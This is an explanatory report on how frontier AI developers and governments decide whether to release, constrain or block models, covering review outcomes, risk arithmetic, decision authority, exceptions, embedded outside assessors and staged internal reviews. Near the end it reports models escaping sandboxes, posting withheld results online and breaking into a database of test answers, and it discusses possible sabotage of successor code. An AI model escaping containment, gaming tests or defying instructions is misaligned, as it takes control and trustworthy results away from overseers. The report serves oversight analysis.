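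Meta's list also omits refusal. Its introduction does tie release to safeguards. If a model would contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario, Meta would deploy it once it had defined, implemented and validated safeguards. Under version 1.1, called Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta would "stop development" and apply a table of measures if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk couldn't be mitigated. The matching sentence in version 2 still refers to a table but drops the promise to stop, so it's no longer clear from that sentence alone what Meta would do.

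Meta applies many constraints through the type of deployment, which staff specify when they plan the model. The types are internal, limited, controlled, closed and open. A controlled deployment goes to a limited percentage of a product's users before wider release.

The 2025 framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI most closely matches the three outcomes used here. It has a green zone for routine release, a yellow zone for controlled release with stronger safeguards, and a red zone for suspending development or release. Because the red zone is a named category, a reviewer can choose refusal as an ordinary result. Someone still has to write the conditions for a model in the yellow zone.

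| | Release | Release with constraints | Block | More evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Authorisation | Every authorisation has terms, and an end date or a review schedule | Denial | Short authorisation for testing, with an end date |
| Microsoft | Passed | Passed with exceptions | Escalated, unless management allows release | The review can't begin |
| OpenAI | Safeguards sufficient | Different deployment conditions | More or better safeguards needed first | Further evaluation |
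| Meta | Approval | Set by the type of deployment | More mitigations needed first | Further testing or information |

### When the answer is "more evidence needed"

OpenAI and Meta both let reviewers answer that they need more evidence. In principle, this blocks the release because nobody has approved the model. But it can also just postpone the decision, since nobody has recorded that the model failed or what result would let it pass. This answer can suit everyone involved because the reviewers avoid refusing their colleagues and the product team keeps its launch plan. A week before the launch, the unfinished test may look like a formality. At OpenAI, the leadership can decide without the advisory group's participation, so an unanswered request for evidence doesn't by itself stop a release.

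More evidence can sometimes change a release decision. Suppose the invented company has made 100 attempts against its complete system and none has succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate is about 3 percent, or 0.048 added events a year, which is above the company's limit of 0.02. If another 200 attempts also failed, the bound would fall to about 1 percent and the model would pass. Now suppose that 12 of the first 100 attempts succeeded. Even if the next 200 all failed, the success rate would be 4 percent, or 0.064 added events a year, still more than three times the limit, so repeating the test would only delay a refusal.

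Reviewers should ask for more evidence only if some realistic result could change the outcome. The request should name the test, the results that would lead to each outcome, and a date. Until the results arrive, reviewers should record a block, so that the model doesn't advance if the test runs late. At Microsoft, the final review couldn't begin until the team had completed its earlier security reviews, and a team that hadn't documented everything required failed immediately.

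Some evidence comes only from real use, such as how often customers accidentally find a way past the filter. The NIST approach of a short approval with an end date is a reasonable model for collecting it. But a trial with real users is a release, so it also has to meet the acceptance criterion.

### Which part of the risk each constraint lowers

A constraint reduces risk only if it lowers a quantity in the risk estimate. The table below uses the terms of the earlier formula and the damage per event.

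| Constraint | What it mainly lowers | How an attacker might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Attempts per year | A false or stolen identity |
| Disabled features | Added chance of success | Other software that does the missing step |
| Usage limits | Share of attempts that pass the safeguards | Several accounts, or patience |
| Monitoring | Share of attempts that pass, and damage per event if investigators act in time | Disguised requests, or work divided between accounts |
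| Staged expansion | Attempts per year, for a while | Waiting for the next stage |
| No release of weights | Share of attempts that pass, by keeping the other safeguards in place | Theft of the weights |

OpenAI lists several of these under "trust-based access". It can give different customers different rate limits, or let only some of them fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). The list also includes measures to stop banned users from opening new accounts in large numbers, because a ban does little to stop an attacker who can easily open another account.

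Features matter because a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it can do as well as what it knows. A model that can run code and read the results will fix mistakes that the user would otherwise have to fix. Disabling code execution reduces the chance of success that the model adds mainly for beginners, because a skilled hacker can run the code on his own computer. A developer should include this reduction in the estimate for the attackers it affects.

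A usage limit may only slow an attacker down. If a project needs fifty prompts and an account gets ten a day, the attacker finishes on the fifth day instead of the first. The limit reduces risk if human investigators look at suspicious accounts within those five days, but it does almost nothing if they take two weeks.

The same kinds of limit can apply to a model that might cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI's examples include restricting the model's access to the internet and to passwords and other credentials, and limiting its ability to keep information between sessions. Developers can also require a person to approve the model's actions. These constraints mainly reduce the chance that a harmful action succeeds, and they are only as reliable as the software that enforces them.

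Staged expansion gives the developer time to find flaws while few people have access. How much it reduces the risk depends on how the developer picks the first users. A Meta controlled deployment might go to 5 percent of a product's users. If the invented company chose 5 percent at random for a month, it would expect 200 × 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.8 serious attempts. This greatly reduces exposure, but the company would also learn little about serious attackers. If attempts arrive at random, there is a 43 percent chance that none occurs during the month, in which case the trial would show no serious misuse even if the safeguards didn't work. The company would still learn about common problems, such as a popular jailbreak that thousands of ordinary users find within days.

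Withholding the weights protects all the other constraints. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter, the monitor or the account limits, and can train away its refusals. For the invented model, that would bring the risk back to 1.6 events a year, eighty times the limit. The developer couldn't undo the release, because it can't delete other people's copies. Meta's framework treats a move from closed to open release as a change that calls for an updated report on the model.

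### Writing a condition that someone can break

A constraint has to reach the staff as a written condition, and many plausible conditions are useless. Here is a bad one:

> The company will strengthen its monitoring for biological misuse as appropriate after launch.

Nobody could show that the company had broken this commitment, because it could hire one investigator in the second year and claim to have complied. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks use similar wording even for pausing development.

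A usable condition states the risk it addresses, how to test compliance, who is responsible, the deadline, and what happens if the test fails. The invented company could write this one for its restricted release:

> Only customers who have passed the identity check may use the model, so that serious attempts stay at or below 62 a year. On the first Monday of each month, outside testers try to open 50 accounts under false identities, and at most 2 may succeed. The head of account security is responsible for the check and reports the result by that Friday. If more than 2 succeed, or no report arrives, the company switches off the model's answers on biology the same day, until the check passes a new test. This approval ends on 30 June.

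The numbers come from the risk estimate. With the identity check, the company expected 40 serious attempts a year instead of 200, and with its current safeguards it would reach its risk limit at about 62. It can therefore let in 22 of the 160 attempts the check is meant to block, or about 14 percent. If 2 of 50 false identities get through in the test, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 12 percent, which is within that limit. If 3 get through, the upper bound is about 15 percent, and the test fails because the company can no longer be confident that it is within its risk limit.

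The condition still has a weakness, because professional criminals may be better at faking an identity than the testers are. But a critic can now state that objection precisely, and the company can respond by hiring better testers.

The missing-report clause matters as much as the numbers, because without it a manager who expects a bad result could delay the test. The company also has to be willing to carry out the consequence. If one late report meant withdrawing the model worldwide, staff would find a reason to accept the report late. Switching off one subject is unpleasant enough to discourage delay, and the company would still do it, provided that the head of account security can order it without asking the head of product.

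### How exceptions become permanent

Suppose the identity check isn't ready at launch, and the company releases the model to everyone anyway under a 90-day exception. With open access, the risk is 0.064 expected events a year, or about 0.016 over the 90 days. That is less than the 0.02 the company accepts for a whole year, so someone could defend the exception. But if the company renews it seven times, it lasts almost two years and the total reaches about 0.13 expected events, which nobody decided to accept.

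Each renewal is easier to justify than the original exception. Customers have built products on the unrestricted model, so ending the exception is more disruptive than refusing it would have been. The product team can also point out that nothing has gone wrong, but this is almost worthless as evidence because the company should expect a quarter without events whether or not the identity check is in place. At 0.064 events a year, the chance of getting through 90 days without an event is 98.4 percent, compared with 99.7 percent with the check.

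An end date on an exception helps only if someone reviews the evidence on that date. NIST lets an official who is renewing an approval choose between a full review and one limited to particular protections. If a long-running exception was granted because an identity check wasn't ready, a limited review could easily confirm that everything else works and miss that the check still doesn't exist. The renewal should begin with the original reason for the exception and establish what the engineers have finished since.

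The simplest remedy is to limit the number of renewals. The company could allow one, for no longer than the original period and with a more senior person's signature. After that, the approval would end automatically unless the model passes in the form being sold. If the company still has no identity check after 180 days, it is selling an open-access model and should judge it as one, in which case the model fails at 0.064 events a year.

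Expiry dates also create problems. Customers who rely on a model need some assurance that it won't be withdrawn the day its approval expires, and a reviewer with forty approvals expiring in the same week will probably renew them all without checking each one properly. A developer can reduce both problems by spreading out the dates and telling customers about them at the start.

### Holds and cancellations

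A block can be a hold, which ends when the developer meets stated conditions, or a cancellation, which is final. A NIST denial is a hold, because the official helps to plan the repairs. Ziosi and colleagues list halting deployment and recalling a released model among the options for AI while the risk remains unacceptable.

Stelling and colleagues argue that if a developer's safeguards can't reach the required level, its framework should commit it to pause development or deployment until they can. The exit condition for that hold would be written in advance. OpenAI's rule for Critical capabilities also imposes a hold, but OpenAI had not written the exit condition when it published the rule. A hold without a prewritten exit condition is hard to end honestly, because the company has to write the test when it already has a finished model to put through it.

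Cancellation makes sense if no constraint the developer can enforce would bring the risk within the limit, or if a safer model will be ready before the repairs are. The decision should also cover the weights, because a cancelled model on a company server can still be stolen, and staff may keep using it. A developer can also effectively cancel a release without deciding to, by leaving the model on hold while nobody works on it. Each hold therefore needs a review date, when the company either continues the repairs or cancels the release and deals with the weights.

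Before a blocked model comes back for another decision, something in the risk estimate has to have changed:

- the model, for instance because engineers have retrained it without the dangerous material;
- the safeguards, such as a filter that now works in rare languages;
- the proposed access, such as vetted customers instead of the public;
- the evidence, such as a laboratory study that shows the model helps novices less than the testers feared.

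A new launch date is not grounds for lifting a block. A looser risk limit counts only if the company changed it for reasons that would apply to every model, and a rival's release counts only if the company's framework already allowed for marginal risk before the block.

Rerunning the same test isn't enough either. Safeguards that let 1 percent of attacks through have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 300 attempts in a run. If the company repeats the run ten times, the chance of at least one clean result rises to about 40 percent, and the company could present that result as proof that the system is safe. To prevent this, reviewers should count every run on the same version of the system, including the failed ones. A new count should start only after the engineers change something that could plausibly stop the attacks that succeeded, and it should begin with those same attacks.

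## Who decides, who advises and who can overrule

Rules about repeat tests and expiry dates work only if somebody has the authority to enforce them. In the invented company, the head of testing can count every failed run and still lose the argument to the head of product, who outranks her. A release decision involves five jobs: producing the evidence, challenging it, recommending a decision, accepting the remaining risk, and having the power to overrule the result.

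Problems start when one person does two of these jobs. If the head of testing is the only person who checks her own report, she is looking for mistakes she has already missed once. If the head of product accepts the risk, the person with the most to gain from Thursday's launch decides whether six leaks in 200 are too many. An adviser who owes her position to the executive she advises may tell him what he wants to hear.

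Overruling makes a company more cautious when a board stops a release its chief executive had approved, and less cautious when a chief executive ships a model against the recommendation of advisers. If a bad release is much worse than a late one, the rules should make it easy to stop an approved release and hard to ship a model against advice.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the evidence | Staff who write the two reports | Internal specialists who draft the Risk Report |
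| Challenges it | Safety Advisory Group, and outside experts if the group asks | Other staff, and outside reviewers in some cases |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body |
| Accepts the risk | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can overrule | Board | Board; the Trust must also approve some reports |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk, to the chief executive or a person he designates. This leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation can reflect the view of just one person, appointed by the executive who receives it.

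Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI's reason is that the group shouldn't be able to "filibuster", or block a decision by never finishing its work. This power covers ordinary launches as well as emergencies. It is sensible in an emergency, when nobody should have to wait for a committee before switching off a dangerous feature, but OpenAI already has a fast-track procedure for emergencies.

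Some smaller rules give the group more influence. It approves the threat models and decides whether the framework covers a particular model when that is unclear. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information, so an executive who ships against the group's advice can expect colleagues to find out. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it doesn't list the group's recommendation among the things it will publish.

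The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024 with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2025) later said the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

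The power to delay a launch is more useful than the power to reverse one, because a reversal can't recall published weights or undo attacks that have already happened. But the committee can delay a launch only if it hears about the problem beforehand. The framework gives it "visibility into processes" but does not require that it see the file before a High-capability model launches.

The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that state attorneys general secured the nonprofit's control over this kind of decision, such as how soon to resume training after a serious incident. The campaign sees early signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising enough oversight. This charge is hard to prove or refute because the campaign had to work from public information,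 which doesn't show how often the committee objects in private.

In the European Union, OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the legal provider of its most capable models, and that company's board of directors also oversees the models' systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the older framework for details of who approves a deployment, so the Irish board's role in a particular launch is unclear.

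### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They receive the Risk Report and colleagues' criticisms of it, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

If both have to approve, the officer has a veto. Its strength depends on who can replace the officer. The policy doesn't settle that, and it has no rule for a disagreement between the two. The officer also interprets the policy, approves individual release decisions, reviews major contracts and proposes amendments. This gives the officer a lot of power. An officer who finds a rule inconvenient can interpret it loosely or propose changing it, though Anthropic's board must approve any change, in consultation with the Long-Term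 Benefit Trust.

The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and are entitled to choose a majority of its directors. In most cases, the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report themselves and then inform the board and the Trust. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

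This is a real check because it requires more signatures for the argument that is easiest to abuse. It also gives management a reason to avoid making that argument in writing. An executive who expects the Trust to object would do better to call the risk low than to call it high but no higher than a rival's. The two executives whose decision would otherwise stand are also the first to judge whether the comparison with rivals played a "major role".

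Approval may also come late, because a Risk Report covers models that Anthropic has already released. The board and the Trust could be asked to approve a report on a model that customers have used for weeks. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, but the approval rule mentions only Risk Reports. Anthropic could close this gap by requiring the board and the Trust to approve the separate analysis before launch.

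Version 3.2, which took effect in April 2026, also gave the Trust powers over external review. According to Anthropic, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. Without such a request, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a set degree and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that the public version leaves out such information.

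The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. They see nearly everything, because Anthropic may remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. But they may receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and they have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can easily arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will work towards finishing the review before the decision and may later require this.

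The Trust can usually order a challenge to the evidence, but it can't refuse a release itself. Its strongest power is indirect, through the directors it chooses. That power is limited because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023.

Anthropic's employees are another check. At least 200 see each final Risk Report unredacted. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and if a complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, the recipients include a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedure, but not whether its decisions were right.

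### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has given the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, which it has since revised, a model that had reached a capability threshold could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. The company named three councils that might review its response to a threshold, two inside Google DeepMind and one at Google, but did not specify which would handle a given case. A committee is harder for one manager to pressure, but when several councils could have made a decision, it is hard to find out afterwards which one made it.

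Meta names individuals, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk. If either signature is enough, a product team can take its request to whichever is more likely to agree.

Microsoft's February 2025 framework gave the decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Staff had to send them the test results and a recommendation arguing that the safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk, and that the model could be deployed securely. Because the recommendation had to argue for release, an executive who relied on it alone might not see the best argument against release unless someone else had the job of writing one.

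### A risk that outranks the manager

None of these five companies clearly ties the rank of the person who may accept a risk to the size of that risk. The US military has required this for decades. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), sorts each hazard by severity and the probability that it causes an accident during the equipment's life. The ranges in brackets are examples from the standard's appendix.

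| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

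Defense Department acquisition rules then determine who may accept the risk at each level. A programme manager, who runs one project, can accept a medium or low risk. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of projects, can accept a serious risk. Only the component acquisition executive, who is in charge of purchasing for a whole service such as the Army, can accept a high risk. The responsible official must accept the risk before any people, equipment or surroundings are exposed to the hazard.

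The standard also requires a "user representative", who speaks for the troops who will operate the equipment, to agree formally to every serious or high risk. A manager under pressure to deliver a vehicle on time therefore can't decide alone that its crew will live with a fire hazard.

An AI company couldn't copy the matrix unchanged. Under the military standard, an accident is "catastrophic" if it could cause a single death or a loss of $10 million, so a crash that kills the driver is in the same column as a pandemic that kills millions. A programme manager could accept the risk of either if its probability were below one in a million. The standard also sets no upper limit on the risk that can be accepted, since a sufficiently senior official can accept even a risk of frequent catastrophic accidents.

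By the military table, the invented company's restricted release is a high risk. At 0.0128 added events a year and $1 billion of damage per event, it is both catastrophic and probable, even though it meets the company's own limit of 0.02. A company that wanted to keep the principle could write its own bands:

| Estimated added events a year | Who may accept the risk | Who must agree first |
|---|---|---|
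| Below 0.0002 | Head of product | Head of testing |
| 0.0002 to 0.002 | A senior executive with no launch target | Head of testing |
| 0.002 to 0.02 | Chief executive | Independent committee of the board |
| Above 0.02 | Nobody | Nobody can agree to it |

The head of product could then approve a new typeface for the chat window alone, while the restricted release would go to the chief executive and the board's committee. At OpenAI, the chief executive can delegate any of these decisions, and the framework sets no minimum rank for the person who decides on a large risk.

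A manager who wants to avoid the next row up has a reason to push the estimate down from 0.0021 to 0.0019. He could also split a launch into five features that each add 0.0018 and stay in the second row, although together they add 0.009 and belong in the third. The company can prevent both by having the testers assign the row and by counting everything that launches within, say, three months as one release.

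The company also needs a rule for uncertain estimates. If it uses the highest row that the plausible range reaches, nobody could accept the restricted release, because the top of that release's range was about 0.12. This rule gives the company a strong reason to pay for better tests, though it seems harsh. Without it, an executive could sign for 0.0128 when the true risk might be ten times as high, and would not have knowingly accepted the larger risk.

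The user representative is the hardest role to apply to AI developers, because no one inside the company represents the bystanders who bear most of the risk. An independent board committee is a rough substitute, and a public authority would probably be a better one.

### One executive or an independent veto

Many managers prefer to give the final decision to one accountable person. If seven committee members approve a model that later contributes to a disaster, each can blame the other six, but a chief executive who approved it alone has no one else to blame. One person can also weigh needs that a safety committee sees less of, such as those of hospitals waiting for a tool that finds flaws in their networks. And a committee with a veto has a reason to refuse too often, since the public will blame it for a catastrophe but will never hear about a medicine that arrived a year late.

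Accountability after a catastrophe is a weak protection. A chief executive can lose a job and a fortune, but that loss is small next to the deaths of thousands of people. Before a release, the incentives favour shipping. Advisers can't correct this if the executive is free to ignore them, as NASA managers did when they overrode engineers who warned against a launch.

Giving a safety committee a veto can stop more bad releases but also delay more good ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that five of every 100 releases the company considers would exceed its risk limit. The chief executive, deciding alone, blocks 70 percent of those five and mistakenly holds back 10 percent of the other 95. On average, he lets 1.5 bad releases through and needlessly delays 9.5 good ones. If a committee with the same error rates can also veto releases, and its mistakes are independent of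 his, only 0.45 bad releases get through, but needless delays rise to about 18. The veto stops roughly one bad release for every eight extra delays.

In the earlier example, the open release would do an expected $64 million of damage a year, while the model offered users $50 million a year more in benefits than a rival's model. Each month of delay costs about $4 million in lost benefits. If each extra delay lasts a month, the delays cost about $36 million a year, while the veto prevents about $67 million of expected harm. If each lasts two months, they cost about $71 million, slightly more than the veto saves. These averages leave out much of what makes a catastrophe worth avoiding, but they suggest that a veto holder needs to decide quickly as well as carefully.

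The calculation also assumes that the chief executive and the committee make mistakes independently. If both read the same test report, and the testers failed to uncover what the model can do, both will approve the model. A veto adds most when its holder can order separate tests. If the chief executive appoints the holders and can replace them after their first refusal, the veto adds almost nothing.

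A board's power to dismiss the chief executive is a poor substitute for the power to delay a launch. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board will rarely try to stop one model if it has to risk the whole company to do so. Directors are more likely to hold back a single launch for three weeks, because that is a much smaller step.

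The two positions can be combined. The chief executive could remain the only person who can accept a risk, and so stay accountable for every model released. An independent committee could hold a release for a fixed time on stated grounds, and only the full board could lift the hold early, in a recorded vote. The executive could then no longer release a model alone over a written objection. The military rule on user representatives works in much the same way.

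### The GPT-4 test in India

A veto also depends on whether those who control the servers need approval before they deploy a model. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases of their most capable models. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

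Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but reversed itself after publication. A spokesman said that Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider release that followed.

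The trial caused no known catastrophe, and a small test of a search engine is far from the most dangerous use of a model. But no software enforced the requirement for the board's approval, so an engineer at Microsoft could send users' queries to the new model whether or not the board had met. The invented company could prevent this by configuring its servers to load only models with a current, signed approval. Someone other than the head of product should then keep the signing key.

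The same case shows why the definition of a release matters. The people who ran the trial may have thought of it as an experiment, and a board that reviews only "launches" would never hear about it. A rule that covers any exposure to users outside the company, however few, makes this mistake less likely.

### What governments can stop

Among outside bodies, the European Commission has the most power. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, but after release the Commission can demand information and evaluate the model. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, where it considers this necessary and appropriate.

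Under the Act, this is a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. Most disputes would probably end this way, but the process may take long enough for an attacker to misuse the model before it finishes.

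California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The act doesn't let officials block the release of a model they consider too dangerous. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

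New York followed a similar path. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped that ban and relies on published frameworks and incident reports, much like California's. According to CSIS, Illinois is moving the same way.

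These laws can still forbid a release indirectly. If OpenAI concluded internally that a model's residual risk was unacceptable and shipped it without further safeguards, it would break its own framework, which California requires it to follow. But the state would have to prove what OpenAI had concluded, and California's maximum penalty is $1 million, while a European fine could reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover.

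A state can also go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the breach of Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and lawsuits are slow, but a judge can compel a company to hand over internal documents. The record of who accepted which risk would be an obvious one to request.

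The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it doesn't allow the government to block a model. Amodei's proposals of 30 November would give American authorities that power by law.

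### Evaluators inside the company

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. It presents this newest form of outside scrutiny partly as a way of keeping its promises under the accord. The organisations challenge the evidence, but the chief executive still decides whether to release.

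Earlier outside reviews were narrower. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in 2025, METR (2025) reviewed its method for testing whether an attacker could retrain the model to cross a danger threshold. The reviewers sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. They worked under a nondisclosure agreement and with a deliberately narrow scope. Such a review can improve a test, but because OpenAI had to approve the public account, readers can't be sure it includes everything the reviewers wanted to publish.

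The 2026 assessors have more access and more freedom to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the four agreements, and ITPro summarises all of them.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
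| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. Many safety researchers say the access provided falls well short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved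 approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's work will be narrower than the method METR had proposed in October, and that Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI concedes in its own announcement that METR's work will be narrower. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

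thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer says her team skipped a test and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report it on her word alone, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't keep Altman's promise.

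More access won't help unless the assessors have time to use it. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

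An assessor who finds a serious flaw two days before a launch can warn OpenAI's staff and later publish a report. The warning would have more effect if it went directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which already has the authority to delay a release. OpenAI could require that a written objection from an embedded assessor delay the launch until the committee answers it in writing.

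## Deciding again: during training, in internal use and after release

An assessor's objection can delay a launch, but staff may already have been using the model for months, and it can do harm in that time. OpenAI disclosed two such cases on consecutive days in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In the first, OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI then withdrew the model. The second was the breach of Hugging Face, in which models without their usual guardrails escaped from a test environment and broke into a database holding the answers to their test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people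 who weren't on board.

People inside the company are another danger, because a malicious employee could misuse the "helpful-only" versions of a model that researchers often test, which don't refuse anything. A model that writes code for its successor could also sabotage the work without anyone noticing. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warned that risks now emerge during development itself. A single decision at public release comes too late to address these risks, and it can't account for anything that changes afterwards.

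### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described how it divides a model's life into three stages. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Protections that carry most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, who train and test it in sealed environments ("sandboxes") | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Alignment, controls in the surrounding system, and monitoring |
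| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Alignment and controls in the surrounding system |

During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it restricts what the model can reach. It now considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access. These restrictions have to loosen when employees start using the model for their jobs. Employees can then give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI watches for models that bypass security restrictions or send sensitive data where they shouldn't.

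A hypothetical training run of 2 million exercises, in which the model tries to break out of its sandbox once per million, shows why the sandbox matters so much at first. A sandbox that stops 99 percent of attempts allows an average of 0.02 escapes per run, while one that stops half allows an average of one. Reinforcement learning also strengthens any behavior that earns a high score, so if an escape leads the model to the right answer, more attempts will probably follow.

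The review before a model moves from research to internal use is difficult because the company is about to loosen the containment it has relied on most. A model that never escaped may be well behaved, or it may have tried repeatedly and failed, so reviewers should count failed attempts as well as escapes. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so a model could apparently enter internal use without the group reviewing it.

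### Safety cases before training continues

A developer can also require approval within the research stage. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case. The journalist 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure, which OpenAI was already putting into practice:

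1. The training team explains how alignment training, sandboxing and monitoring keep the run safe.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
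4. During the run, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is a good idea because it makes somebody responsible for making the best argument against going ahead. The individual vetoes are stricter than OpenAI's published rules for a release, where the chief executive can overrule his advisers. But as The Indian Express points out, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore give the head of safety a veto over a training run but not over the launch of the finished model.

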